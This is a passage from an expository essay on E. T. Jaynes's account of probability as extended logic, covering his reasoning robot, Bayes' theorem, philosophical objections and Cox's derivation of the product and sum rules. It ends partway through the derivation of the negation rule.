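# Probability as Extended Logic: E. T. Jaynes's Reasoning Robot and the Case for Bayesian Probability as the Standard of Rational Belief

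## Jaynes's reasoning robot and the claim built on it

Probability as extended logic is the view that the rules of probability are rules of reasoning, which determine how strongly to believe a statement when the available information neither proves nor refutes it. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998) gave the view its best-known modern form. He argued that anyone who measures degrees of belief with numbers must follow the rules of probability or break some basic requirement of consistency or common sense. His approach is a form of Bayesianism, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Bayesians use probability to describe states of belief or knowledge, which they revise as evidence comes in.

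Jaynes begins *Probability Theory*, published posthumously in 2003, with a policeman on an empty street at night. The policeman hears a burglar alarm, sees a jewellery shop with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out through it with a bag of jewels. He decides at once that the man is a thief, although he can't deduce this from what he saw. The man could be the shop's owner, who was walking home from a masquerade without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and who went in to protect his stock. Hardly anyone would believe that story, but nothing the policeman saw rules it out.

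The policeman's reasoning looks weak when written out abstractly: if A is true, B becomes more plausible; B is true; therefore A becomes more plausible. Yet in this case it carries almost the force of proof. Its strength also depends on what policemen have seen before. Jaynes imagines a world in which every policeman meets such scenes several times a night and the masked man always turns out to be innocent. The police would soon stop taking notice. The same sight and the same form of argument can therefore support near certainty or almost no suspicion, and a theory of plausible reasoning has to account for the difference.

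### Jaynes and his sources

Jaynes grew up in Parkersburg, Iowa, and worked on microwaves for Sperry Gyroscope and then for the US Navy. He earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1950 under the physicist Eugene Wigner. After a decade at Stanford, he moved in 1960 to Washington University in St. Louis, where he stayed until he retired. Physics Today's *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000), an obituary by three colleagues, records that *Physical Review* published his early work on probability in physics against its referee's advice, and that mainstream journals often rejected his manuscripts.

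Jaynes took most of his theory from other people and readily credited them. The idea that probability is common sense turned into calculation came from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, and a notation for the plausibility of one statement given another came from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Jaynes (1995), in the draft of *Probability Theory*, traced his interest in the subject to Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who in 1939 had published a full theory of scientific inference on Laplace's lines. He soon discovered the work of three others. The mathematician George Pólya had catalogued, in qualitative terms, the patterns of plausible reasoning that mathematicians use before they have a proof. The physicist Richard Cox had shown in 1946 that consistency severely restricts the rules for handling numerical plausibilities. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had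 found a measure of uncertainty, entropy, which Jaynes later used to turn information into probabilities.

Jaynes's own contribution was to combine Pólya's conditions with Cox's mathematics and conclude that only one set of rules satisfies the conditions. *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?*, a Stanford laboratory report of 1959, already contains this thesis. In it, Jaynes also admits that two years earlier he had considered Laplace's theory and the frequency theory of probability equals that happened to share the same mathematics. He now thought the frequency theory was a special case of Laplace's.

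The book grew out of lectures that Jaynes began writing in 1956, and he never finished it. The manuscript went online while he was still alive and, according to *Honesty in Inference* (2004), American Scientist's review of the published version, achieved cult status there. G. Larry Bretthorst, a former student, edited it after Jaynes's death. He refused to write the missing chapters because readers could not have told his work from Jaynes's. Instead, he set the reader an exercise where Jaynes had marked a gap with "much more coming".

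### Why a robot

Jaynes asked which rules a machine should follow if someone were to build one that does useful plausible reasoning. He could have asked how human brains manage what the policeman does, but he thought that question hopeless for his purposes, because nobody understood brains well enough to answer it and people quarrelled over it bitterly. Real people also often reason badly, and he did not want to reproduce their mistakes. His topic, he wrote, was "the normative principles of logic, and not the principles of psychology", meaning how one ought to reason rather than how people do.

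A machine needs complete instructions, so its designer has to choose how it will reason and cannot leave any step to unstated intuition. Jaynes wrote down a few requirements, which he called desiderata: the robot should represent plausibility by real numbers, agree in its general direction with common sense, and be consistent. He avoided the word "axioms" because desiderata state goals and do not assert that anything is true. A mathematical argument is then needed to establish whether any set of rules can meet all the goals together. His test for including a desideratum was whether a rational person who noticed that they were violating it would want to revise their thinking.

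Jaynes invites anyone who finds his robot's reasoning alien to design a different robot, and adds that if readers do come to trust his, that will be "an accomplishment of the theory, not a premise". Because readers are free to refuse, his derivation can show only that a reasoner who meets the desiderata must use probability, not that everyone ought to want the desiderata. Someone who rejects one of them, such as the requirement that plausibilities be represented by real numbers, has made no mistake that the mathematics could expose, and much of the serious criticism of Jaynes starts from such a rejection.

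Jaynes was also modest about how much of a mind the robot captures. People judge whether a statement is plausible, but also whether it is welcome, important, morally right or funny. They make several of these judgements at once on hearing that their mother-in-law has just wrecked their new car, whereas they judge hardly anything except plausibility when they hear a claim about the refractive index of water. The robot judges only plausibility. Jaynes asked only whether one could give a robot a unique numerical measure of plausibility without running into contradictions, and he did not claim that human minds have one.

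### Notation and Bayes' theorem

The robot reasons about propositions, which are statements that are definitely true or false, even if no one can find out which. "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" is a proposition, although historians may never settle it, but the claim that Beethoven's music is more consistently good than Berlioz's is an opinion and doesn't qualify.

Capital letters stand for propositions, AB for "A and B are both true", and not-A for the denial of A. The symbol A|B, read "A given B", stands for the plausibility of A to a reasoner who knows that B is true. Once plausibilities obey the rules of probability, the notation changes to P(A|B). Jaynes insisted on writing the reasoner's existing information to the right of the bar because the plausibility of a proposition changes with that information, as the policeman's case shows.

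Two rules carry the theory. The product rule is P(AB|C) = P(A|BC) P(B|C), and the sum rule is P(A|C) + P(not-A|C) = 1. Since AB and BA are the same proposition, the product rule also gives P(AB|C) = P(B|AC) P(A|C). Setting the two expressions for P(AB|C) equal and dividing by P(B|C) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(A|BC) = P(A|C) × P(B|AC) / P(B|C)

Let A be a hypothesis, B some new data and C the background information. P(A|C) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(B|AC) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(A|BC) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. The denominator, P(B|C), is the probability of the data whether or not the hypothesis is true. It equals P(B|AC) P(A|C) + P(B|not-A, C) P(not-A|C), where the first term covers the case in which the hypothesis is true and the second the case in which it is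 false.

We can apply this to the policeman with some invented numbers. Let A be "this man is a thief" and B the scene at the window. Suppose that one man in 1,000 on that street at that hour is a thief, so the prior is 0.001, and that a thief would present such a scene with probability 0.01 and an honest man with probability one in ten million. Thieves then contribute 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 to the denominator, and honest men about 0.0000001. The posterior is 0.00001 / 0.0000101, or about 99%. In the world where honest men often climb out of shop windows, suppose the probability for an honest man is one in 1,000 instead. The denominator grows to about 0.00101, and the posterior falls to about 1%, even though the scene and the prior are the same.

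The theorem also gives the size of the increase. It multiplies the prior by P(B|AC) / P(B|C), which is about 990 in the first world and about 10 in the second. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so a large rise in the probability of A requires data that were very improbable beforehand. Jaynes explains the policeman's confidence in the same way, saying that such behaviour is extremely rare given everything policemen know, and that no policeman has ever seen it from an innocent man.

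### Three readings of probability

Bayes' theorem is undisputed as mathematics, but people disagree about what a probability measures, and therefore about which propositions can have one.

On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the limit of its relative frequency as the number of trials grows without end. Heads has probability one half because about half of the tosses in a very long run come up heads. This reading gives no direct answer to the policeman's question, because the man he sees tonight either is a thief or is not, and there is no run of trials in which he is a thief 99% of the time. A frequentist can ask how often masked men climbing out of shop windows turn out to be thieves, but that question is about a class of men rather than this man.

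The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti championed the personal reading, in which a probability is one person's degree of belief, or credence. A person's credences should fit together according to the rules of probability, but two people with the same evidence can hold different credences and both be rational.

Jaynes held that a probability expresses a logical relation between a proposition and a body of information. He said it describes the knowledge of the robot, or of anyone else who has the same information and reasons by the same desiderata. He was willing to call probabilities subjective, because they describe knowledge and cannot be measured in a laboratory, and also objective, because the reasoner's hopes and personality do not affect them. The physicist Baierlein (2004), in his review *Probability Theory*, places him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school.

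There are other readings besides these three. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes five concepts of probability, including propensity, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. According to the encyclopedia, none of the five covers every legitimate use of the word. That leaves room for accepting both frequencies and degrees of belief as distinct concepts of probability. Jaynes would have accepted part of this view. *Clearing Up Mysteries* (Jaynes, 1989) defines a frequency as a property of the real world that one measures or estimates, and a probability as something a reasoner assigns to represent a state of knowledge. Jaynes objected to treating probabilities as properties of the world too.

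He called that mistake the mind projection fallacy, which means treating a feature of one's own thinking as a feature of nature. He compared it to a film projector, which makes marks on a small strip of film look like objects moving across a large screen. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, recalls that the idea came to him only in late 1987, after some forty years of unease with arguments he had met as a student. One was the standard lesson that our inability to tell two particles apart changes how they behave. He distinguished two forms of the error. In one, people take something they have imagined for a real property of nature. In the other, they do not know what will happen and conclude that it is not determined in nature. A coin toss can illustrate the fallacy. "The probability of heads is one half" may mean that the speaker has no reason to expect heads over tails, which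 is a claim about the speaker's information. If it is taken as a claim about the coin, it predicts the results of long runs of tosses, and the speaker's ignorance does not support that prediction.

The diagnosis works well for coins, whose flight follows ordinary mechanics. It is weaker in quantum physics, where Jaynes most wanted to use it. He argued that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, only that nobody has found one. That is fair, but failing to rule out a hidden cause is no evidence that one exists. In *A Backward Look to the Future*, Jaynes conceded that the fate of his ideas about quantum theory would depend on the facts of nature, not on his arguments. His account of reasoning does not depend on those ideas being right, because a robot that knew of a genuine physical chance could treat it as one more piece of information.

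### Four claims in one

"Probability theory is the logic of science" sounds like a single thesis. It bundles together at least four, and someone can accept some of them while refusing others:

1. A degree of belief is a single number.
2. These numbers obey the product and sum rules.
3. Beliefs change by conditioning: on learning E and nothing more, a reasoner makes the old P(A|E) the new probability of A.
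4. The information fixes the numbers, so that two reasoners with the same information must assign the same probabilities.

The claim about conditioning is that a person who learns E should change their probability for A from P(A|C) to P(A|EC). This goes beyond the product rule, which only relates probabilities to one another, because it concerns how a person's probabilities should change over time. It is easy to overlook because Jaynes's notation marks the change only by adding a letter behind the bar. Jaynes made the claim without reservation, calling Bayes' theorem the general rule for updating any state of knowledge.

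Other Bayesians disagree with different parts of Jaynes's position. De Finetti and most of his followers accept single numbers, the two rules and conditioning, but deny that information determines the starting probabilities. Jaynes long thought of de Finetti as a close ally, but eventually decided that they shared little more than a loose philosophical outlook. Keynes thought that evidence does determine how strongly a proposition should be believed, but that many of these degrees of belief have no numerical value and some cannot be compared with each other. Defenders of imprecise probability also reject the single number, and represent a state of belief with a range or set of probabilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey kept the numbers and rules but treated conditioning as a special case, since a glimpse of cloth by candlelight may change someone's opinion of its colour without making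 any proposition certain.

The claim that information determines the probabilities is the least widely accepted. Philosophers call positions of this kind objective Bayesianism, and Williamson's (2005) survey lists dependence on the choice of language and the burden of computation among the challenges they face. Jaynes proved the claim for one simple case. When the information gives no reason to prefer any of n exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, each gets probability 1/n. For richer information he offered further principles, chiefly maximum entropy, and he called the general problem open-ended. In the early Stanford paper, he argued that many more such principles must remain to be discovered, because our brains turn raw information into judgements of probability every day. But different people often reach different judgements from the same information, as de Finetti would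 have expected.

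## What it means to say that probability extends logic

In deductive logic, B follows from A if B cannot be false while A is true. Most pairs of propositions are not related in this way. A dark, cloudy sky, for example, entails neither rain nor a dry day. Those who say that probability extends logic mean that A can support B to some degree without proving it, and that P(B|A) measures that degree. The probability is 1 if A proves B and 0 if A refutes B.

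The word "extends" can be given an exact meaning. In *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, Van Horn (2017) took four properties of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and required any system of plausible reasoning to keep them. Logically equivalent statements must be interchangeable. Introducing a new symbol as shorthand must not change the plausibility of other statements. Adding irrelevant information must not change it either. If A implies B on the given information but B does not imply A, then A must be less plausible than B. Van Horn proved that any system with these properties has the same structure as probability on a finite set of cases. The last requirement is strong because it gives every case that the information leaves open a probability above zero.

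### Deduction and the weak syllogisms

Suppose the background information C includes the premise "A implies B". In formal logic this means only that A is not true while B is false. It does not mean that anyone could derive B from A, still less that A causes B. It follows that P(A and not-B|C) = 0, and therefore that P(AB|C) = P(A|C). The product rule then gives

P(B|AC) = P(AB|C) / P(A|C) = 1

P(A|not-B, C) = P(A and not-B|C) / P(not-B|C) = 0

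provided the divisors are not zero. These are the two valid patterns of deduction from the premise: A is true, so B is true; and B is false, so A is false. Jaynes calls them the strong syllogisms.

Deductive logic has no advice for someone who knows that A implies B and then learns that B is true. Jaynes's example is rain by ten in the morning (A), which implies clouds before ten (B). Since P(B|AC) = 1, Bayes' theorem reduces to

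P(A|BC) = P(A|C) / P(B|C)

The divisor is at most 1, so seeing clouds cannot make rain less probable. It makes rain more probable unless clouds were already certain or rain was already impossible. If rain has probability 0.2 and clouds 0.5, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.4. Where nine mornings in ten are cloudy, it raises that probability only to about 0.22.

The rules also cover learning that A is false. This removes one possible reason for B, so B becomes less plausible. With the first set of numbers, the probability of clouds on a morning without rain is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.375. The policeman's reasoning uses a weaker premise, that A only makes B more probable. Whenever A raises the probability of B, B raises the probability of A by the same factor, P(B|AC) / P(B|C). Unlike entailment, support is therefore always mutual.

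### Where the likeness ends

In propositional logic, the truth values of A and B determine whether "A and B" is true, but their probabilities do not determine the probability of "A and B". It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, and quite plausible that they have black hair, and it is plausible enough that they have both. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue, and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but hardly anyone has both. Jaynes used this case to rule out any formula that computes the plausibility of "A and B" from the plausibilities of A and B alone. If A and B each have probability one half, "A and B" can have any probability from zero to one half.

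A reasoner therefore has to keep track of combinations. Four propositions can be true or false together in 16 ways, and the robot may need a probability for each. Once it has them, the rules determine the probabilities of all 65,536 logically distinct statements it can build from the four propositions. Ordinary logic still supplies the list of combinations and determines which statements are true in each. For this kind of reason, the philosopher David Christensen prefers to describe probability as ordinary logic applied to degrees of belief rather than as a new logic.

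If B follows deductively from A, it also follows from A together with any other premises. A high probability, however, can fall when new evidence arrives. The policeman who is 99% sure that he is looking at a thief will change his mind on learning that the man owns the shop. Jaynes therefore required the robot to use all its relevant evidence, whereas in a valid deduction one can safely ignore the premises one doesn't need.

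Conditionals are a subtler case. To judge "if the die shows an even number, it shows a six", people suppose that the number is even (A) and ask how probable a six (B) then is. They get one third, which is P(B|A). But the formal "A implies B" is false only when the die shows a two or a four, so its probability is two thirds. The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that no way of defining the conditional as a proposition makes its probability equal P(B|A) in general.

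Suppose that some proposition, written A→B, had probability P(B|A) whatever the reasoner's information. A reasoner who learned B would give it probability P(B|AB) = 1, and one who learned not-B would give it P(B|A, not-B) = 0. Before learning either, the reasoner must average the two:

P(A→B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not-B) = P(B)

So P(B|A) would equal P(B), and A could never be relevant to B. For the die, one third would have to equal one sixth. The bar in P(B|A) therefore does not combine two propositions into a new one, as "and" does. Some philosophers, following Ernest Adams, conclude that such conditionals do not state propositions. This is not a problem for the robot, since it can calculate P(B|A) without assigning a probability to any "if" statement.

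### Logical and causal dependence

In P(A|B), B need not cause A or happen before it. Rain at ten implies clouds at a quarter to ten but does not cause them. Jaynes illustrated this with an urn that holds one red ball and one white. Someone draws both, one after the other, without looking. The robot assigns a probability of one half to red on the first draw. If it then learns that the second ball was red, that probability falls to 0, although the second draw cannot have affected the first. In larger urns too, when balls are drawn without replacement, learning that a later draw was red changes the probability of red on an earlier draw exactly as much as learning that the earlier draw was red would change the probability of red on the later one.

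Less specific information about later draws can also change the probability of an earlier one. If three balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding two red and two white, the probability that the first is red is 1/2. It drops to 1/3 if the robot learns that the second is red. Jaynes reports that most people expect a probability below 1/3 if the robot learns only that at least one of the second and third is red, but it is 2/5. In the full order of four balls, the two red ones are equally likely to occupy any of six pairs of places. This information rules out only the pair "first and fourth", and two of the remaining five pairs have red first.

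Jaynes used these results to argue against the physicist Oliver Penrose, who had made it an axiom that probabilities about the present depend only on earlier events, and against Karl Popper, who held that probabilities are physical propensities of an experimental set-up. A defender of propensities can reply that only probabilities running forward in time are propensities. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the probabilities that run backward, which archaeologists use routinely. Jaynes still allowed claims about causes. The robot can weigh the evidence for "This medicine shortens the illness" as it would for any other proposition.

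### Keynes, Ramsey and Carnap

Keynes treated probability as a logical relation before Jaynes did. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he held that premises stand in an objective "probability relation" to a conclusion, with entailment as the extreme case. He thought people can perceive this relation directly in simple cases, much as they can see that a simple argument is valid.

Frank Ramsey, a young philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, replied in 1926 that he could not perceive any such relation between propositions, and that he suspected nobody else could. Even for propositions as simple as "this is red" and "that is blue", he remarked, no one claims to be sure how strongly one supports the other. If someone asked him, he would imagine knowing only the one and guess how confident he would be of the other. His answer would describe his own beliefs, and Ramsey went on to base probability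 on the beliefs of individuals.

Jaynes escapes part of this objection because he derives the rules from requirements on a reasoner and needs no special perception to find them. But the rules alone do not determine how strongly "this is red" supports "that is blue", and neither does his proof for equal probabilities. Ramsey's example therefore still counts against the claim that information always determines the probabilities.

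The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define the relation instead of perceiving it. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he took a simple formal language and assigned a weight to every complete description of a world that can be written in it. The degree to which evidence e supports a hypothesis h is then the total weight of the descriptions in which both are true, divided by the total weight of those in which e is true. Logic did not determine the weights. By 1952 Carnap had a continuum of weightings, which differed in how quickly a reasoner learns from experience, and he treated the choice between them as partly practical.

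### Quantifiers and general laws

Cox's theorem and Van Horn's both concern propositional logic, which treats each proposition as a unit with no internal structure. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his website Meaningness, that propositional logic is only the weakest part of logic. It represents "All men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three separate letters, so it cannot show that the third follows from the first two. Predicate logic can, because it represents the structure within propositions and has the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Mathematicians usually mean predicate logic when they speak of logic, and they need it for statements that relate several things, such as "every vertebrate has a father".

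Jaynes dismissed this complaint under the heading "Nitpicking". He called the quantifiers mere abbreviations for familiar phrases and said that anyone who writes in plain English is already using all the predicate logic the theory needs. This reply is too quick, because a robot that applies the product and sum rules to three propositions, each represented only by a letter, cannot derive the fact that two of them entail the third. Someone has to put that fact into the robot's background information, and whoever does so is using predicate logic, in English or in symbols.

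Probability can handle quantified statements about a finite number of things, because "all the ravens are black" is then just a long "and" statement. A commenter on Van Horn's post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* proposes a world of ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. The birds can be coloured in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. Assigning a probability to each colouring determines the probability of every statement about the birds' colours, however many quantifiers it contains.

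Chapman also overstates his case. He imagines DNA tests that suggest Arthur and Harold are both fathers of Edward, and claims that probability theory cannot use them to revise the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Blais, in *Probability Does Extend Logic*, answers that one can treat the general claims as rival hypotheses. Let "every vertebrate has one father" have prior probability 0.99 and "some have two" 0.01. Suppose these test results have probability one in 10,000 if the first claim is true, through laboratory error, and one in 100 if the second is. Bayes' theorem then lowers the probability of the first claim to about 50%.

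Infinite domains need an extra rule, which logicians supplied in the 1960s. Haim Gaifman (1964) considered languages with a name for every individual. He required the probability of "everything is F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n individuals are all F. He proved that the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers then determine those of all other sentences. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss (1966) extended this work to languages with infinitely long sentences. So probability extends to predicate logic, but with a condition on limits that Cox's and Van Horn's theorems do not provide.

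Chapman also doubts that anyone can say in general what a sentence means when it has a probability inside a quantifier inside another probability. Joseph Halpern gave such sentences an exact meaning in 1990, but he and Martín Abadi later proved that no complete set of proof rules for them exists.

A more awkward problem is that general laws can end up with probability zero. The standard example is Laplace's treatment of the sunrise, which assumes that the sun rises on some unknown proportion of days and that every proportion between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. After n sunrises in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is about 0.9999 when n is 10,000. The probability that the next m days all bring a sunrise is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), which is only about one half for another 10,000 days and shrinks towards zero as m grows. The reasoner is therefore nearly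 certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, but gives probability zero to the law that it always rises. Carnap's systems had the same defect.

This result comes from the prior, not from the rules of probability. Jeffreys gave half of the prior probability to the law itself and spread the other half evenly over the proportions. The law predicts n sunrises with probability 1, and the spread-out alternative predicts them with probability 1 / (n + 1), so the posterior of the law is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 2/3 after one sunrise and 11/12 after ten. A law can therefore gain support from its instances, just as rain does from clouds, but only if the reasoner gave it some prior probability, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior and a prior of zero stays zero.

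### Does this answer Hume?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past. Logic provides none, since nature could change its course without contradiction. Experience provides none either, unless one already assumes that past experience is a guide to the future.

In *From Hume to Jaynes*, Costa (2025) argues that Jaynes's theory dissolves the problem of induction. On his account, people need neither a proof that nature is uniform nor any assumption about nature, as long as they keep their beliefs coherent and update them by Bayes' theorem. For example, someone who has seen n sunrises expects another with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2), and if the sun fails to rise one day, the same theorem lowers that expectation.

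But coherence does not imply that formula. A reasoner could give every possible sequence of sunrises and failures the same probability, a weighting that Carnap considered and rejected. After 10,000 sunrises, this reasoner would still give the next one a probability of one half, because the sequence that continues with a sunrise was as probable as the one that continues with a failure. Another reasoner might favour sequences in which the sun stops rising after a long run, and so become more confident with each sunrise that the next one will fail. Both reasoners obey the product and sum rules and condition on everything they see. Costa gets his answer by spreading probability evenly over proportions rather than sequences, and Hume would ask what justifies that choice. Appealing to indifference doesn't settle the question, because both ways of spreading the probability treat some set of possibilities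 as equally probable.

Costa concedes that logic does not determine the priors. He objects that Jeffreys's prior only displaces the problem of induction, but his own solution does the same. He also argues that coherent reasoners approach the truth in the long run under broad conditions. Those conditions include a prior that allows learning, and the reasoner who assigns every sequence equal probability will never learn anything about tomorrow.

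Hume's question is therefore still open. Bayesians can say only that if a person's prior opinions allow the past to bear on the future, the rules of probability determine how much each observation should count. The philosopher Colin Howson defended this position in 2000, comparing priors to the premises of a deductive argument, which logic doesn't supply either. Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, goes further and denies that there are any universal rules of inductive inference. He holds that particular facts about a subject justify inductions in it. A chemist who has melted one sample of bismuth can predict the melting point of the rest, but one who has melted a single piece of wax cannot, because bismuth is an element and waxes are varied mixtures. A Bayesian can express this difference in the priors, but only after learning it from chemistry.

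## How the product and sum rules follow from consistency

Jaynes took the core of his derivation from Cox. In *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* (1946), Cox derived the rules of probability from ordinary logic and two assumptions about degrees of belief. The first is that the plausibility of a proposition determines the plausibility of its denial. The second is that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. Cox gave a longer version of the argument in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961).

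Cox illustrated the assumption about "and" with the medieval *Travels* of Sir John Mandeville, which reports that on a clear day one can see Noah's Ark on top of Mount Ararat. For this to be plausible on Sir John's word, it must be plausible that he wrote from memory rather than making the story up. Supposing he wrote from memory, it must be plausible that his memory was sound. Supposing both, it must be plausible that what he or his informants saw was the Ark. Cox found the same structure in a run of luck at dice, which any throw can end, and in a long bank statement, where one error in addition can make the total wrong.

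### The desiderata

Jaynes built these assumptions into his three desiderata, the last of which has three parts:

- I. The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- II. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense.
- IIIa. If it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result.
- IIIb. It takes into account all the evidence it has that bears on a question.
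- IIIc. It represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities. If it knows the same things in two problems, apart from the names of the propositions, it assigns the same plausibilities in both.

Jaynes called conditions I, II and IIIa "structural" because they concern the inner workings of the robot's brain. IIIb and IIIc are "interface" conditions, which connect the robot to the information it receives. Deriving the product and sum rules requires only the structural conditions.

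Desideratum I comes with the conventions that a larger number means a greater plausibility and that a tiny change in plausibility means a tiny change in the number. Desideratum II is vaguer, but Jaynes used it to require that if new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then not-A must become less plausible and AB must not become less plausible. This fixes the direction of each change but not its size. Jaynes did not require the robot to reason from contradictory premises, so A|BC is undefined if B and C cannot both be true.

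### What the plausibility of "A and B" depends on

The robot might use four numbers to find AB|C: A|C, B|C, A|BC and B|AC. The example of the blue left eye and the brown right eye showed that A|C and B|C alone are not enough. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, a guide to Cox's theorem, adds that if A and not-A were equally plausible, a formula that used only the separate plausibilities would have to give the contradiction "A and not-A" the same plausibility as "A and A".

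Jaynes chose B|C and A|BC instead. To decide that AB is true, the robot can first decide that B is true and then, having accepted B, decide that A is true. If B is false, AB is false whatever else the robot knows, so it has no use for A|C. If B is the blue left eye and A the brown right eye, A|BC is very low, which makes the combination implausible. The rule therefore has the form

AB|C = F(B|C, A|BC)

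where F is some function still to be found. The robot could equally well start with A and use A|C and B|AC. AB and BA are the same proposition, so by IIIa it must get the same answer.

This choice of inputs is natural, but the argument for it is not quite conclusive. Jaynes relied on the engineer Myron Tribus, who had checked all eleven ways of using two or more of the four numbers. Tribus reported that only Jaynes's pair, and the same pair with A and B swapped, work in every extreme case. The pair A|BC and B|AC fails, for instance, when A and B are the same proposition, because both numbers then represent certainty even if A is very implausible. Van Horn agreed about the pairs but could not rule out formulas that use three or all four of the numbers. He kept Jaynes's form because it is the simplest and he knew of nobody who had objected to it.

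Common sense also requires F to be continuous and to rise when either input rises, unless the other input represents impossibility.

### Three propositions in two orders

Mandeville's story has three parts, and the robot can combine their plausibilities in two ways. Let A be "what he saw was the Ark", B "his memory was sound", C "he wrote from memory", and D the background information. Let x be the plausibility of C given D, written C|D. Similarly, let y be B|CD and z be A|BCD.

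The robot can first combine B and C, which gives BC|D = F(x, y), and then bring in A. Or it can suppose C and combine A and B, which gives AB|CD = F(y, z), and then bring in C. Both routes lead to the plausibility of ABC, so IIIa requires

F[F(x, y), z] = F[x, F(y, z)]

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation, and Niels Henrik Abel studied it in 1826. Multiplication satisfies it. If x, y and z are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, combining x and y first gives 0.45 × 0.2, and combining y and z first gives 0.9 × 0.1. Both equal 0.09. A robot that averaged instead would get 0.45 the first way and 0.625 the second, so it would assign two different plausibilities to the same story.

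Other rules besides multiplication also pass the consistency test. For example, a robot could compute F from the formula 1/F = 1/x + 1/y − 1. It would combine two plausibilities of 1/2 into 1/3, and three of them into 1/4, regardless of the order in which it combined them. This rule is multiplication on another scale. If we replace each number x with w(x) = e^(1 − 1/x), then 1/2 becomes about 0.368 and 1/3 becomes about 0.135, which is 0.368 squared.

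Cox's result is that every acceptable F is multiplication in disguise. There is always a scale w on which

w(AB|C) = w(B|C) × w(A|BC)

We can see why without calculus. We choose a plausibility u between impossibility and certainty and combine it with itself repeatedly. Because grouping makes no difference, the result depends only on the number of copies of u, so we can label each result with that number. Combining a result made from j copies with one made from k copies gives the result for j + k copies. Fractional labels fill the gaps between whole numbers, so a plausibility that gives u when combined with itself has the label 1/2. Combining two plausibilities therefore adds their labels. If we define w as one half raised to the power of the label, adding labels multiplies the values of w, since (1/2)^j × (1/2)^k = (1/2)^(j + k).

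Cox's own proof uses calculus, and readers can skip this paragraph and the next without losing the argument. Write F₁ and F₂ for the derivatives of F with respect to its first and second inputs, G for F₂/F₁, and v for F(y, z). Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and then y, and eliminating the factor that the two results share, gives

G(x, v) F₁(y, z) = G(x, y)

G(x, v) F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) G(y, z)

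The z-derivative of the upper left-hand side equals the y-derivative of the lower one. Since z does not appear in G(x, y), both derivatives are zero, so the product G(x, y) G(y, z) does not depend on y. This requires G(x, y) = r H(x)/H(y) for some constant r and some function H. Substituting this back gives dv/H(v) = dy/H(y) + r dz/H(z). With w(x) defined as the exponential of the integral of dx/H(x), this integrates to w(v) = w(y) w(z)^r, and the associativity equation then requires r = 1. The proof assumes that F has derivatives, but the mathematician János Aczél later proved the result without that assumption, in eleven pages of his book.

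The multiplication rule also determines the ends of the scale. If C makes A certain, AB is as plausible as B, so multiplying by w(A|C) must change nothing, and w(A|C) must be 1. If C makes A impossible, AB is impossible too, so w(A|C) must stay the same when multiplied by w(B|C), whatever B is, which is true only of zero and infinity. Jaynes chose zero without loss of generality, because replacing w by 1/w turns a scale on which impossibility is infinite into one on which it is zero. Cox treated even the 1 for certainty as a convention. People who say they are "95 per cent certain" are using a scale on which certainty is 100, and when they multiply two values on that scale they must divide the product by 100.

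### From "and" to "not"

On the scale w, let S be the function that turns the plausibility of a proposition into the plausibility of its denial. It must decrease throughout, from S(0) = 1 to S(1) = 0. Denying a proposition twice restores it, so S[S(x)] = x. Many functions meet these conditions, including S(x) = 1 − x and S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x). The second turns 1/2 into 1/3 and 1/3 back into 1/2.

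The multiplication rule excludes most of them. Suppose the robot knows that at least one of A and B is true, and let x = w(A|C) and y = w(B|C). It can calculate the plausibility of AB by starting from A. Whenever B is false, A must be true, so "A and not-B" is the same as not-B and has plausibility S(y). Dividing by x gives the plausibility of not-B once the robot accepts A. Applying S turns this into the plausibility of B once the robot accepts A, and multiplying by x gives the plausibility of AB. The robot could also start from B. By IIIa the answers must agree:

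x S[S(y)/x] = y S[S(x)/y]

We can check this with a bag of ten balls numbered 1 to 10. Someone draws a ball, and the robot gives each number a plausibility of 0.1. Let A be "the number is 8 or lower" and B "the number is 6 or higher", so that x = 0.8 and y = 0.5. If the plausibility of a denial is S(x) = 1 − x, we can calculate the plausibility that A and B are both true in two ways. Starting from A gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.5/0.8) = 0.3, and starting from B gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3. Both agree with a direct count, since three of the ten balls (6, 7 and 8) fit both descriptions. If the robot instead used S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), it would get about 0.329 starting from A and 0.318 starting from B, and so give the same proposition two different plausibilities.

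To solve the equation in general, Cox differentiated it until he could put everything involving S(y)/x on one side and everything involving S(x)/y on the other. These two quantities can vary independently, so both sides must equal the same constant. Integrating the result leaves only one family of solutions:

S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m)

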